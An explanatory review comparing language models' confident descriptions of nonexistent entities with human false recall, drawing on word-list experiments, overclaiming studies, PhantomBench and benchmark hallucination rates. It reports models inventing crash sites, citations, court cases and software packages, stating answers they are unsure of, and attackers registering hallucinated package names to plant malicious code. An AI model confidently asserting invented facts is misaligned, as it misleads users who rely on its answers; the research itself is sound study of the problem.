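# Why language models confidently recall things that never existed: a comparison with human false memory

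## What false recall is, in people and in language models

False recall means reporting something as a memory when one never encountered it. Psychologists have studied such errors in people since at least the 1930s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make errors that look much the same. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked several models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an event that never happened. A program had made up the name by combining pieces of real ones. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Qwen 3 8B, a model from Alibaba, replied that no well-documented event of that name seemed to exist.

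Machine learning researchers call Gemma's reply a hallucination, their general word for fluent output that the facts do not support. The word also covers wrong dates and inaccurate summaries. This report is about a narrower error, describing a nonexistent entity with a plausible name as though it were familiar. Memory researchers can produce a similar error in healthy people almost at will, and they have several theories of why it happens. Whether those theories apply to models depends on how alike the two errors are.

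### How a language model stores what it has read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The chatbot picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It doesn't have to pick the most likely one every time. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains that a little variety makes the prose sound more human.

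The probabilities come from training. The model works through an enormous body of text and at each position predicts the next token. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. After each batch of text the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights or parameters, in the direction that lowers L. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion of them, according to Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. Truth has no term of its own in the formula, so a false sentence costs no more than a true one if both are equally predictable. Developers afterwards fine-tune the model on people's judgments of its answers. Accuracy is one of the aims at that stage, and it also affects how readily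 the model answers or declines.

A model's weights hold whatever it keeps from training, which researchers call its parametric memory. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but its weights don't contain separate records for each topic, so a program can't look up "train crashes" and find that there is no entry. The context window is the text that the model can read directly while it answers, such as the user's question, the earlier conversation and any web page that a search tool has fetched. The model is roughly in the position of a student sitting a closed-book exam, with the question paper as its context window.

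To produce an answer, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents the token as a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. This vector depends on the preceding text, so "crash" has a different vector after "train" than after "stock market". Researchers can record hidden states and train a small classifier, called a probe, to read properties from them. This lets them test whether anything inside a model marks a name as unknown even while the model is describing what the name supposedly refers to.

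### The word-list experiment

The standard laboratory demonstration of false recall goes back to the psychologist James Deese, who published it in 1959 to little notice. Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived it in *Creating False Memories*, and psychologists now call it the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure. The experimenter chooses a word, such as "sleep", and makes a list by looking up the words people most often associate with it, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". The list leaves out "sleep" itself, which is called the critical lure.

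In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, 36 undergraduates at Rice University heard six lists of twelve words, at about one word every second and a half. After each list they had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered, with instructions to be reasonably confident of every word and not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. They wrote down some other wrong word for only 14% of the lists, so they were not guessing wildly. When the lure appeared, it came on average about four-fifths of the way through what a student wrote.

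The students then took a recognition test, rating each of 42 words on a four-point scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old", where "old" meant the word had been on a list.

| Word on the test | Judged old | Sure it was old | Sure it was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard on a list | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | near 0% | 44% |
| Unrelated | 2% | near 0% | 80% |

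The students were very good at rejecting unrelated words and nearly helpless against the lures.

For the second experiment, Roediger and McDermott made 24 lists of fifteen words. Thirty students each heard sixteen of the lists, recalling the words after eight of them and doing arithmetic after the other eight. The eight lists they didn't hear served as a baseline. False recall of the lure rose to 55%, against 47% for words that the students had heard in the middle of a list. On the final recognition test, the students said they had heard the lure 81% of the time for lists they had recalled, 72% for lists followed by arithmetic, and 16% for lists they had never heard. The error therefore came from hearing the related words, not simply from a tendency to say yes to the lures.

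The most surprising result was that students often reported vividly remembering words they had not heard. For each word they thought had been on a list, they wrote whether they "remembered" it, meaning that they could relive hearing it (for example, by recalling the speaker's voice or the word before it), or merely "knew" that it had been there. In earlier studies, people had mostly said they "knew" the words they falsely recognised, and Roediger and McDermott expected the same. When students had recalled the list before the recognition test, they claimed to remember 72% of the lures they falsely recognised, the same share as for words they had heard. When they had done arithmetic instead, the share for lures was 53%.

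The effect was this large partly because of which lists and subjects were used. Nearly all six lists in the first experiment came from those that had produced the most false recalls in Deese's subjects. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built to cause false memories and found that some worked much better than others. In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, the only student with no false recalls had noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word, and they replaced her results with another student's. These choices don't undermine the finding, but the 55% figure applies to effective lists and people who don't suspect their purpose.

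### Telling old from new, and being willing to say yes

Two people can make the same number of false reports for different reasons. One may be unable to tell old words from new. The other may tell them apart quite well but say yes on thin evidence. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, which starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of old items that a person calls old, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new items that the person calls old. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two are:

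d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures how much evidence the person requires before saying yes.

Suppose Anna accepts 84% of the old words on a test and 16% of the new ones. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and her criterion is 0. Ben accepts only 50% of the old words and 2% of the new ones. His d′ is 0 − (−2.05), again about 2, but his criterion is about 1. Ben makes far fewer false reports than Anna, but his memory is about as good as hers. He is more cautious, which also leads him to reject half of the old words.

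Applied to the group averages in the table, the formula gives a rough d′ of 3.1 between heard words and unrelated ones, 1.9 between heard words and weakly related ones, and 0.09 between heard words and critical lures. The last figure rises to about 0.5 when only the answers the students were sure of are counted. The students could therefore distinguish, to some extent, words they had heard from words they had only been led to think of, but this showed up mainly in the answers they were sure of.

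The same arithmetic works for a model if describing a real entity counts as a hit and describing an invented one counts as a false alarm. Declining to answer, or saying that the thing does not seem to exist, counts as abstention and corresponds to calling a word new. A model that abstains on everything will never invent a train crash, but it will also be useless. Jung and Gonen found that the models which abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate of invention is not by itself evidence that a model can distinguish real names from invented ones.

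### Lies, mistakes and damaged memories

The Rice students believed they had heard the word, so they were not lying. Whether a model believes what it says is a harder question, but the distinction between lying and false recall is still useful. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* treats "lying" in pursuit of a reward as a separate mechanism from fluently making something up.

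Ordinary mistakes, which get a detail wrong about something real, are different again. That work gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Asked for its target, a model sometimes named the correct mutation of the protein KRAS and sometimes a neighbouring one. The Delta Air train crash never happened, so any detail a model gives about it is wrong. This makes invented names convenient for research, because nobody has to look up the right answer to mark the reply.

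Repeating a falsehood that one has read is not false recall either. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a skin condition, "bixonimania", supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much. They uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, as Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT was soon suggesting bixonimania to people with sore eyes. Like the train crash, the disease never existed, but text about it did, and a chatbot could find that text in training or through a search. A chatbot that repeats the text is repeating a false source, and its memory, if that is the right word, may be working well.

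The clinical condition closest to false recall is confabulation, in which patients fill gaps in memory with invented or distorted events and believe them. Psychiatrists have described it as "honest lying". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, list dementia, Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, schizophrenia, head injury and stroke among the conditions in which it occurs. Clinicians call it provoked confabulation when a question triggers it, and chatbots also usually invent things in response to a question. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, trace confabulation to failures in tracking where a memory came from, placing events in order, and checking a memory before voicing it. The students in Houston had no such impairment. Their errors came from ordinary memory under good conditions, minutes after hearing the words. The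 experimenters also knew exactly which words the students had heard, whereas a clinician seldom has so complete a record of a patient's life.

### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Several clinicians want to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation" for language models. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Smith and colleagues write that the model "is not 'seeing' something that is not there" but making things up. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, agrees that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the newer term is kinder to people with mental illness and does not suggest malice. De Boer and colleagues also prefer it for text, but would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs, which have a sound signal to misinterpret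 and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

However, "hallucination" is more widely used, and even Smith and colleagues grant that more people understand it. "Confabulation" also brings its own assumptions. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome has lost memories or retrieves real ones out of order, whereas a model that places an imaginary crash in North Tarrytown had no memory to lose.

Researchers disagree about what "confabulation" means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes from one run to the next for no relevant reason. On that definition, a model that invented the same crash site every time would not be confabulating. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies the word to errors that no change at the time of answering can fix, and contrasts them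 with semantic illusions, where the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. Its main example of an illusion is a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. de Boer and colleagues use the same question as an example of confabulation. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the term "hallucination" across several fields, also found little agreement about what that term covers.

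Pantsar and Fabry would drop both words, along with a third candidate, "bullshitting". They hold that a metaphor can fail because the two things are too unlike, because there is no workable mapping between their parts, or because the source of the metaphor is itself obscure. They think none of the current metaphors helps anyone understand chatbots' factual mistakes, and they ask what would be lost by giving these metaphors up.

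It is probably least troublesome to keep "hallucination" as the field's loose general term and reserve "confabulation" for clinical cases. "False recall" can then name the specific error, in people or in models, without implying that a model has experiences. Because this term is also borrowed from psychology, Pantsar and Fabry's three tests apply to it too. It passes the obscurity test, since the word-list experiment is among the best-specified procedures in the study of memory.

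### Training as study, the question as test

The parts of a human false-memory experiment can also be mapped onto a language model. Training is the study phase, the user's question is the test, and an invented but well-formed entity is the lure.

Jung and Gonen used a program to build fake names from parts of real ones. To invent an entity, the program took a pattern common in real names, such as "Methods in", and joined it to a rarer phrase from another name, such as "Intelligent Human". To invent a technical term, it replaced half the words in a real one, sometimes with blends it made up, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". It then discarded any result that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The parts of each remaining name had very likely appeared many times in the model's training data,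 but the full name very likely never had. Similarly, "sleep" is missing from the list of words that people are asked to remember, but related words such as "bed" and "pillow" are on it.

It is not yet clear whether the two errors are similar enough for theories of one to explain the other. The comparison may fail in several places.

The students were wrong about an episode. They already knew the word "sleep" and were mistaken only about whether a particular voice had said it that morning. As de Boer and colleagues point out, language models lack episodic memory, and the notes some chatbots now keep on their users are explicit records, separate from anything learned in training. When a model describes the Delta Air train crash, it is wrong about whether the crash happened at all. Researchers can make the test more like the students' by putting a word list in the context window, but the experiment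 then no longer tests parametric memory.

There is also no reason to think that a model has anything like the experience behind a "remember" judgment. A model can output the words "I remember", but it produces them by predicting tokens, as it does every other phrase. The 1995 study's most distinctive finding, that people relive events that never occurred, may have no counterpart in a model, but researchers can still compare how often people and models answer yes or no.

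The two cases also differ in scale. The students heard fifteen words at a time, so researchers know for certain whether a word was on the list. Dolma alone holds more than a hundred billion times as many tokens, and outsiders cannot inspect the training text of most models, so researchers can only infer that a model never encountered a concept. A search of Dolma for exact matches will miss a concept that the corpus describes in other words, and Dolma's text stops in 2023. OLMo-7B, one of the models that Jung and Gonen tested, avoids part of this problem because its developers trained it on Dolma.

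Finally, the tests use different kinds of questions. In free recall, the students produced the lure unaided, much as a chatbot does when it cites a nonexistent court case. A question about the Delta Air train crash supplies the lure. "Does this exist?" is fairly close to a recognition test, but "Where did it happen?" assumes that the event was real, as the question about Moses does. The Rice students were not asked a question of that kind, such as when in the list they had heard "sleep".

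## How often models describe things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen tested language models on a very large number of invented things. They asked the models whether the things existed, and also asked questions that presumed they did. Nearly every model was better at denying that a thing existed than at declining to explain it.

### How PhantomBench works

PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented names. About 36,900 are technical terms, and the rest are names of entities such as festivals, elections, accidents and books. Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of real names from 17 sets, including medical terms, science glossaries, English legal terms and events listed in Wikidata, a public database. The results include "contempt bonis", the "Dock Hill miners' strike" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". To remove any real names, they searched Dolma for each candidate in four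 styles of capitalisation.

Two fluent English speakers then rated a sample of the names. They found the invented ones about as plausible as rare real ones, although the invented entities seemed vaguer. A few of the invented names do have some meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis" never appears in Dolma, but dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, and levamisole is a real drug that can damage skin. A model that explained the phrase without a caveat would count as hallucinating, even though a doctor might explain it the same way. Such cases probably inflate the hallucination rates for medical terms a little.

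Each model answered questions about whether the thing exists, what it means, and when and where it began or happened. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the model had abstained in each reply. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with four human judges at least as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model did not abstain.

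### Asking whether, and asking what

Six small models with publicly available weights completed the full benchmark. On average, they treated an invented name as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Hallucination rates across all questions ranged from 7.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

Jung and Gonen tested more models, 21 in all, on smaller sets of names. The table shows how often some of these models accepted or described 1,200 invented entities.

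| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, is the most striking case. It rejected about 95% of the invented entities when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for 80% of them when asked where they were.

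The model might lean towards "no" whenever a question raises the possibility that something isn't real, so we can't conclude that it recognises the thing as invented and answers anyway. Such a lean would be a strict criterion rather than good sensitivity, and only the model's answers to the same questions about real things could distinguish the two. Jung and Gonen compared invented names with common real ones, and most models abstained much more on the invented ones. However, that comparison pools all four kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether models make the same distinction on existence questions alone.

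Presumption explains only part of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B answered that an invented entity existed more often than it gave a date for one, even though asking for a date presumes existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date or a place calls for one specific answer, while almost any plausible answer will do for a question about meaning. Consistent with this, questions about the origin of an invented term's name, its uses and its relation to other concepts led to more inventions than questions about dates and places. Questions that presume existence therefore seem most likely to produce inventions when many answers would be plausible.

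People are also sensitive to what a question presupposes. In *Eyewitness Testimony* (1975), Loftus and Zanni showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some of them questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and others "Did you see the broken headlight?" When the object had not been in the film, 7% of those asked with "a" said yes, compared with 15% of those asked with "the". Students asked with "the" were also less likely to answer "I don't know". Presuming questions similarly increase false reports and reduce abstention in GPT-OSS.

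False reports roughly doubled in both studies, probably by coincidence. Loftus and Zanni changed a single word, and their students could still answer "no". PhantomBench changes the whole question, and a model asked "where?" has to reject the question to answer correctly. A closer test for models would keep everything else fixed and compare "Have you heard of a train crash called the Delta Air crash?" with "Have you heard of the Delta Air train crash?"

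### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models are not reliably better at spotting invented names, even though they know more real ones. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave a location for 33% of invented entities. The rate fell to 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model but rose to 43% for the 32-billion-parameter one. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model gave a location for 4%, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so for 36%. These increases are only weak evidence that size itself does harm, because developers may not fine-tune all the models in a family in the same way.

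The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse than most of the others on presuming questions. Something other than reasoning may account for the gap, because most of the models they were compared with came from different families. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS from low to medium reasoning, the share of invented entities for which it supplied a date fell from 56% to 38%. These rates leave out attempts that hit the length limit before giving any answer, which happened often at the medium setting.

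Specialist training had mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, described 47% of invented medical terms, against 90% for the general model. But BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral, described 76%, against 67% for the general model. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, described 90% of invented legal terms, against 64% for the general model.

### People who claim to know made-up things

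Psychologists call it overclaiming when people say they know of things that do not exist. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) developed a test for it in *The Over-Claiming Technique*. People rate how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, a fifth of which are invented. The physics items, for example, include the invented "plates of parallax" alongside real terms such as "plate tectonics". The invented term is made from real parts, like the names in PhantomBench. Paulhus and colleagues scored the answers with signal detection to separate what people knew from how readily they claimed to know it.

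In one respect, overclaiming resembles models' errors more closely than the word-list experiment does, because someone who claims to know about plates of parallax is wrong about the world rather than about something they recently experienced.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked who overclaims most. In their first study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were made up ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the made-up terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. Further studies found the same link within other subjects, such as biology, and it persisted when the researchers warned people that some of the terms were fictitious.

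Atir and colleagues also tested whether feeling like an expert makes people claim to know things that do not exist, because the earlier results could have meant only that boastful people boast about everything. They gave some participants an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and gave others a hard quiz or none. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to say they were familiar with places that did not exist, so feeling like an expert was at least part of the cause.

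SaulLM's results only loosely resemble human overclaiming. MedGemma's results show the opposite pattern, and nobody measured how expert either model "felt", if that means anything. Training on legal text may simply have made SaulLM more likely to continue any legal-sounding question in a legal style. People may also overclaim to look or feel clever, whereas a model may guess because its training rewarded guessing.

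The two kinds of test also measure different responses. In overclaiming studies, people rate how familiar a term is, from not at all to very, and even a modest rating for a made-up term counts as a false claim. A model that describes an invented festival writes a paragraph with a founding date and a city. Overclaiming studies show that healthy adults often accept made-up terms as familiar, but not how many would also invent details about them.

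### Rare things and invented ones

For comparison, Jung and Gonen also asked about real things, some common (appearing at least 500 times in Dolma) and some rare (appearing no more than 15 times). They compared how often models abstained across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of names. Abstention rates for invented names correlated closely with those for rare real names (0.755, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but much less with those for common names (0.322).

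They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones in testing, so researchers don't need to find experts to check the answers. The correlation means that the rates rise and fall together, but they may not be equal. It also draws repeatedly on the same eight models, some of which are more cautious than others about everything. But that general caution should also raise the correlation with common names, which is much weaker. Many models therefore seem to have trouble distinguishing a real thing that was rare in their training data from a thing that never existed.

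Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the most cautious about both invented and real names. Part of their caution about real names may be reasonable. A model asked where a common scientific term was "discovered" may reply that the term has no single place of discovery. The judge counts this as abstention, even though the model recognised the term. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions by type and found that such replies were more frequent for common names than for rare or invented ones.

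A model that declines to describe an invented thing can still get other facts wrong in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had counted as abstentions and found specific factual claims about related topics in 23 of them. Of those 23 replies, 11 included a claim that was false or referred to something that does not exist.

### Current frontier models

The strongest model in PhantomBench is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now several generations behind. The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from tests that use hard questions about real things. These tests measure a closely related tendency, to guess rather than abstain when the model lacks the answer.

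The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs one such test on models from many developers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

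A low rate on this measure doesn't mean that a model knows a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and from the two scores one can work out how often a model guessed:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
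| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |

Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it lacked the correct answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three, compared with about one in nine for Gemini. Anna and Ben differed in the same way in the earlier example, except that the one who guessed more did not also know more.

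Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its own tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results on the public questions from the same benchmark. Without web search, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, after Anthropic's test, which probably explains much of the gap between 57 and 46. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model sometimes confidently stated answers it was unsure of.

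OpenAI tests its models on conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The improvement was largest when the models did little reasoning.

The headline figures for Astra are less settled. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement. On launch day, OpenAI changed Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of performance, and it kept changing the hallucination figures afterwards. Astra does much better than Sol in either version, but the size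 of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI's system card counts replies that contain any error, so its percentages are not comparable with those from Artificial Analysis.

Developers have published less about how web search changes these rates. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying OpenAI's figures, gives an average rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, and a lower rate when the model could browse the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often decline to answer when asked about the study's invented names, probably because the search finds nothing.

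A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, comes closer than the tests above to showing what a frontier model does when a question presumes something false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, says that Mythos Preview rejected 80% of the false premises, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. However, *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that what appears to be the same chart is captioned "Dishonesty rate". Taken literally, that caption would make Mythos Preview the worst of the three. The summary's reading is more likely, since the model did better than earlier ones on nearly all the other honesty tests, but it still means that Mythos Preview failed to reject one false premise in five.

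### Invented references and software packages

In everyday use, a model often supplies the invented name itself, as in free recall. Invented references are the best-known example. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on psychiatric disorders. Of the 176 works it cited, 35 did not exist. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, which is heavily studied, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures. This fits the PhantomBench finding on rare concepts. Nearly half of the references to real works also contained errors, but those are mistakes about things that exist.

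Some invented references get past authors and reviewers, even when the authors specialize in machine learning. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. It confirmed about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers, or about 1% of those accepted.

Language models also invent court decisions. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which invented material had come before a court. His list includes only the inventions that somebody caught, so it can't be used to work out how often models invent material.

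For *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked language models specific questions about federal court cases. Error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. Most of the questions concerned real cases, so these figures include wrong details as well as outright inventions. The researchers also asked questions with false premises, such as why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but models often gave reasons for her supposed dissent.

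Invented software packages are easier to count, because public registries list the real ones. A package is ready-made code that a programmer installs by name. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code and compared the packages they recommended with the registries for two programming languages, Python and JavaScript. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for models with downloadable weights. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. These models are also old now, and a current coding agent can try to install a package and detect that the installation fails.

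The models often repeated their inventions. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name every time, so these were not the arbitrary, shifting answers that some researchers call "confabulation". The repetition creates a security risk, because an attacker can find a name that a model tends to invent, register a package under it and fill the package with malicious code.

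Spracklen and colleagues then asked four of the models whether particular packages were real. Three of the models answered correctly more than three-quarters of the time, and the packages included some they had invented.

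## Whether models falsely recognise words from a list

The word-list experiment is easy to run on a chatbot. A researcher pastes the lists into the context window, tells the model to study them, and then asks about one word at a time. Two teams have done this and found broadly similar error rates, but drew nearly opposite conclusions.

### Two attempts at the experiment

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) used the 1995 procedure to test GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The model read 120 words from eight lists and then labelled 48 test words "old" or "new", either immediately or after some arithmetic. It labelled every studied word "old" in both conditions. It also labelled 11.4% of the critical lures "old", compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. Two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, labelled every lure "new".

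de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six models 12 lists (18, according to their appendix). They used 30 versions of the prompt, because small changes in wording or punctuation can alter a model's answers. The table shows their results alongside those for GPT-4.1 and the Rice students.

| | Studied words recognised | Errors on unrelated words | Errors on critical lures |
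|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (Cao and colleagues) | 100% | 5.3% | 11.4% |
| Students, 1995 | 86% | 2% | 84% |

Qwen2 7B made the most errors on lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors came from a general bias towards answering yes and not from the lists. The small Gemma model shows the clearest human-like effect, since it accepted one lure in five but no unrelated words.

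Cao and colleagues conclude that models, like people, are prone to false memories, while de Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not. They disagree mainly because they ask different questions. Cao and colleagues ask whether models, like people, make more errors on lures than on other new words, and GPT-4.1 does. De Langis and colleagues ask whether the effect is anywhere near as large as in people. Their three large models scored between 98.9% and 100% on the lures, while they report people's accuracy as 30% in their main text and 63% in their appendix.

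The data support de Langis and colleagues. Each GPT-4.1 test contained only eight lures related to the studied lists, so 11.4% is slightly less than one word per test. Cao and colleagues give no error bars for this figure, and it is only six percentage points from the figure for other new words. Two of the three models they tested showed no effect. In the 1995 experiment that they followed, hearing and recalling a list raised students' acceptance of its lure from 16% to 81%. A few models do seem slightly more likely to accept lures than other new words, but neither study found anything resembling the human result.

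### Pairs made from familiar parts

Cao and colleagues got a much larger effect from another classic procedure. In a fan experiment, people study facts such as "The nurse is in the studio" and then judge which facts they have seen. The false facts pair a studied person with a studied place that did not go together in the list. An item's "fan" is the number of studied facts it appears in. People usually get slower or less accurate as fan increases.

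For their largest version, Cao and colleagues generated nonsense names for objects and places so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge. The fan was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20. GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs in random order, then judged those pairs and 980 recombined ones. They ran this five times with new names, for a total of 9,800 judgments.

The model recognised almost all the studied pairs, with a hit rate of 0.970 at fan 1 and 0.988 at fan 20. But over the same range, its false-alarm rate for recombined pairs, which it had never read, rose from 0.169 to 0.525. The increase began at fan 3.

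Cao and colleagues also recorded how strongly the model favoured each answer, using the score

a = log [P(old) / P(new)],

which is zero when the two answers are equally likely. The average for recombined pairs climbed from about −4.7 to about 0. The average for studied pairs rose too, from about 6.6 to 8.3. Everything built from frequently repeated parts looked more familiar, whether or not the model had read the combination. From the hit and false-alarm rates, one can work out that d′ fell from about 2.8 to 2.2 and the criterion from about −0.5 to −1.2. So the model became somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and also much readier to say "old". The decline in d′ was not steady from one level to the next.

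Human results are similar. Cao and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross in which false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, while hits did not fall consistently.

The figures for the highest fans need some caution. Cao and colleagues generated 20 objects and 20 places for each level, which allows only 400 pairs. At fan 20, the model studied 400 pairs. If these used only that level's objects and places, no unused pairs were left, so the recombined pairs must have included items from other levels. There would also have been too few unused pairs at fan 12. This makes the 0.525 harder to interpret, but it does not affect the rise that began at fan 3.

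Invented names such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" are also recombinations. "Melbourne" and "Short Film Festival" each appear in many real names, so each has a high fan. If parametric memory behaves as GPT-4.1 did with the list, a model should accept an invented name more readily when more real names share its parts. The fan experiment can't test this, because the model had all 980 pairs in its context. Researchers could check it by counting how many real names in Dolma contain each part of the names in PhantomBench.

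### Why the context window is the wrong place to look

The word-list experiment measures memory only because the students no longer had the list. If they had kept a printed copy, they could have checked that "sleep" wasn't on it and answered correctly without relying on memory.

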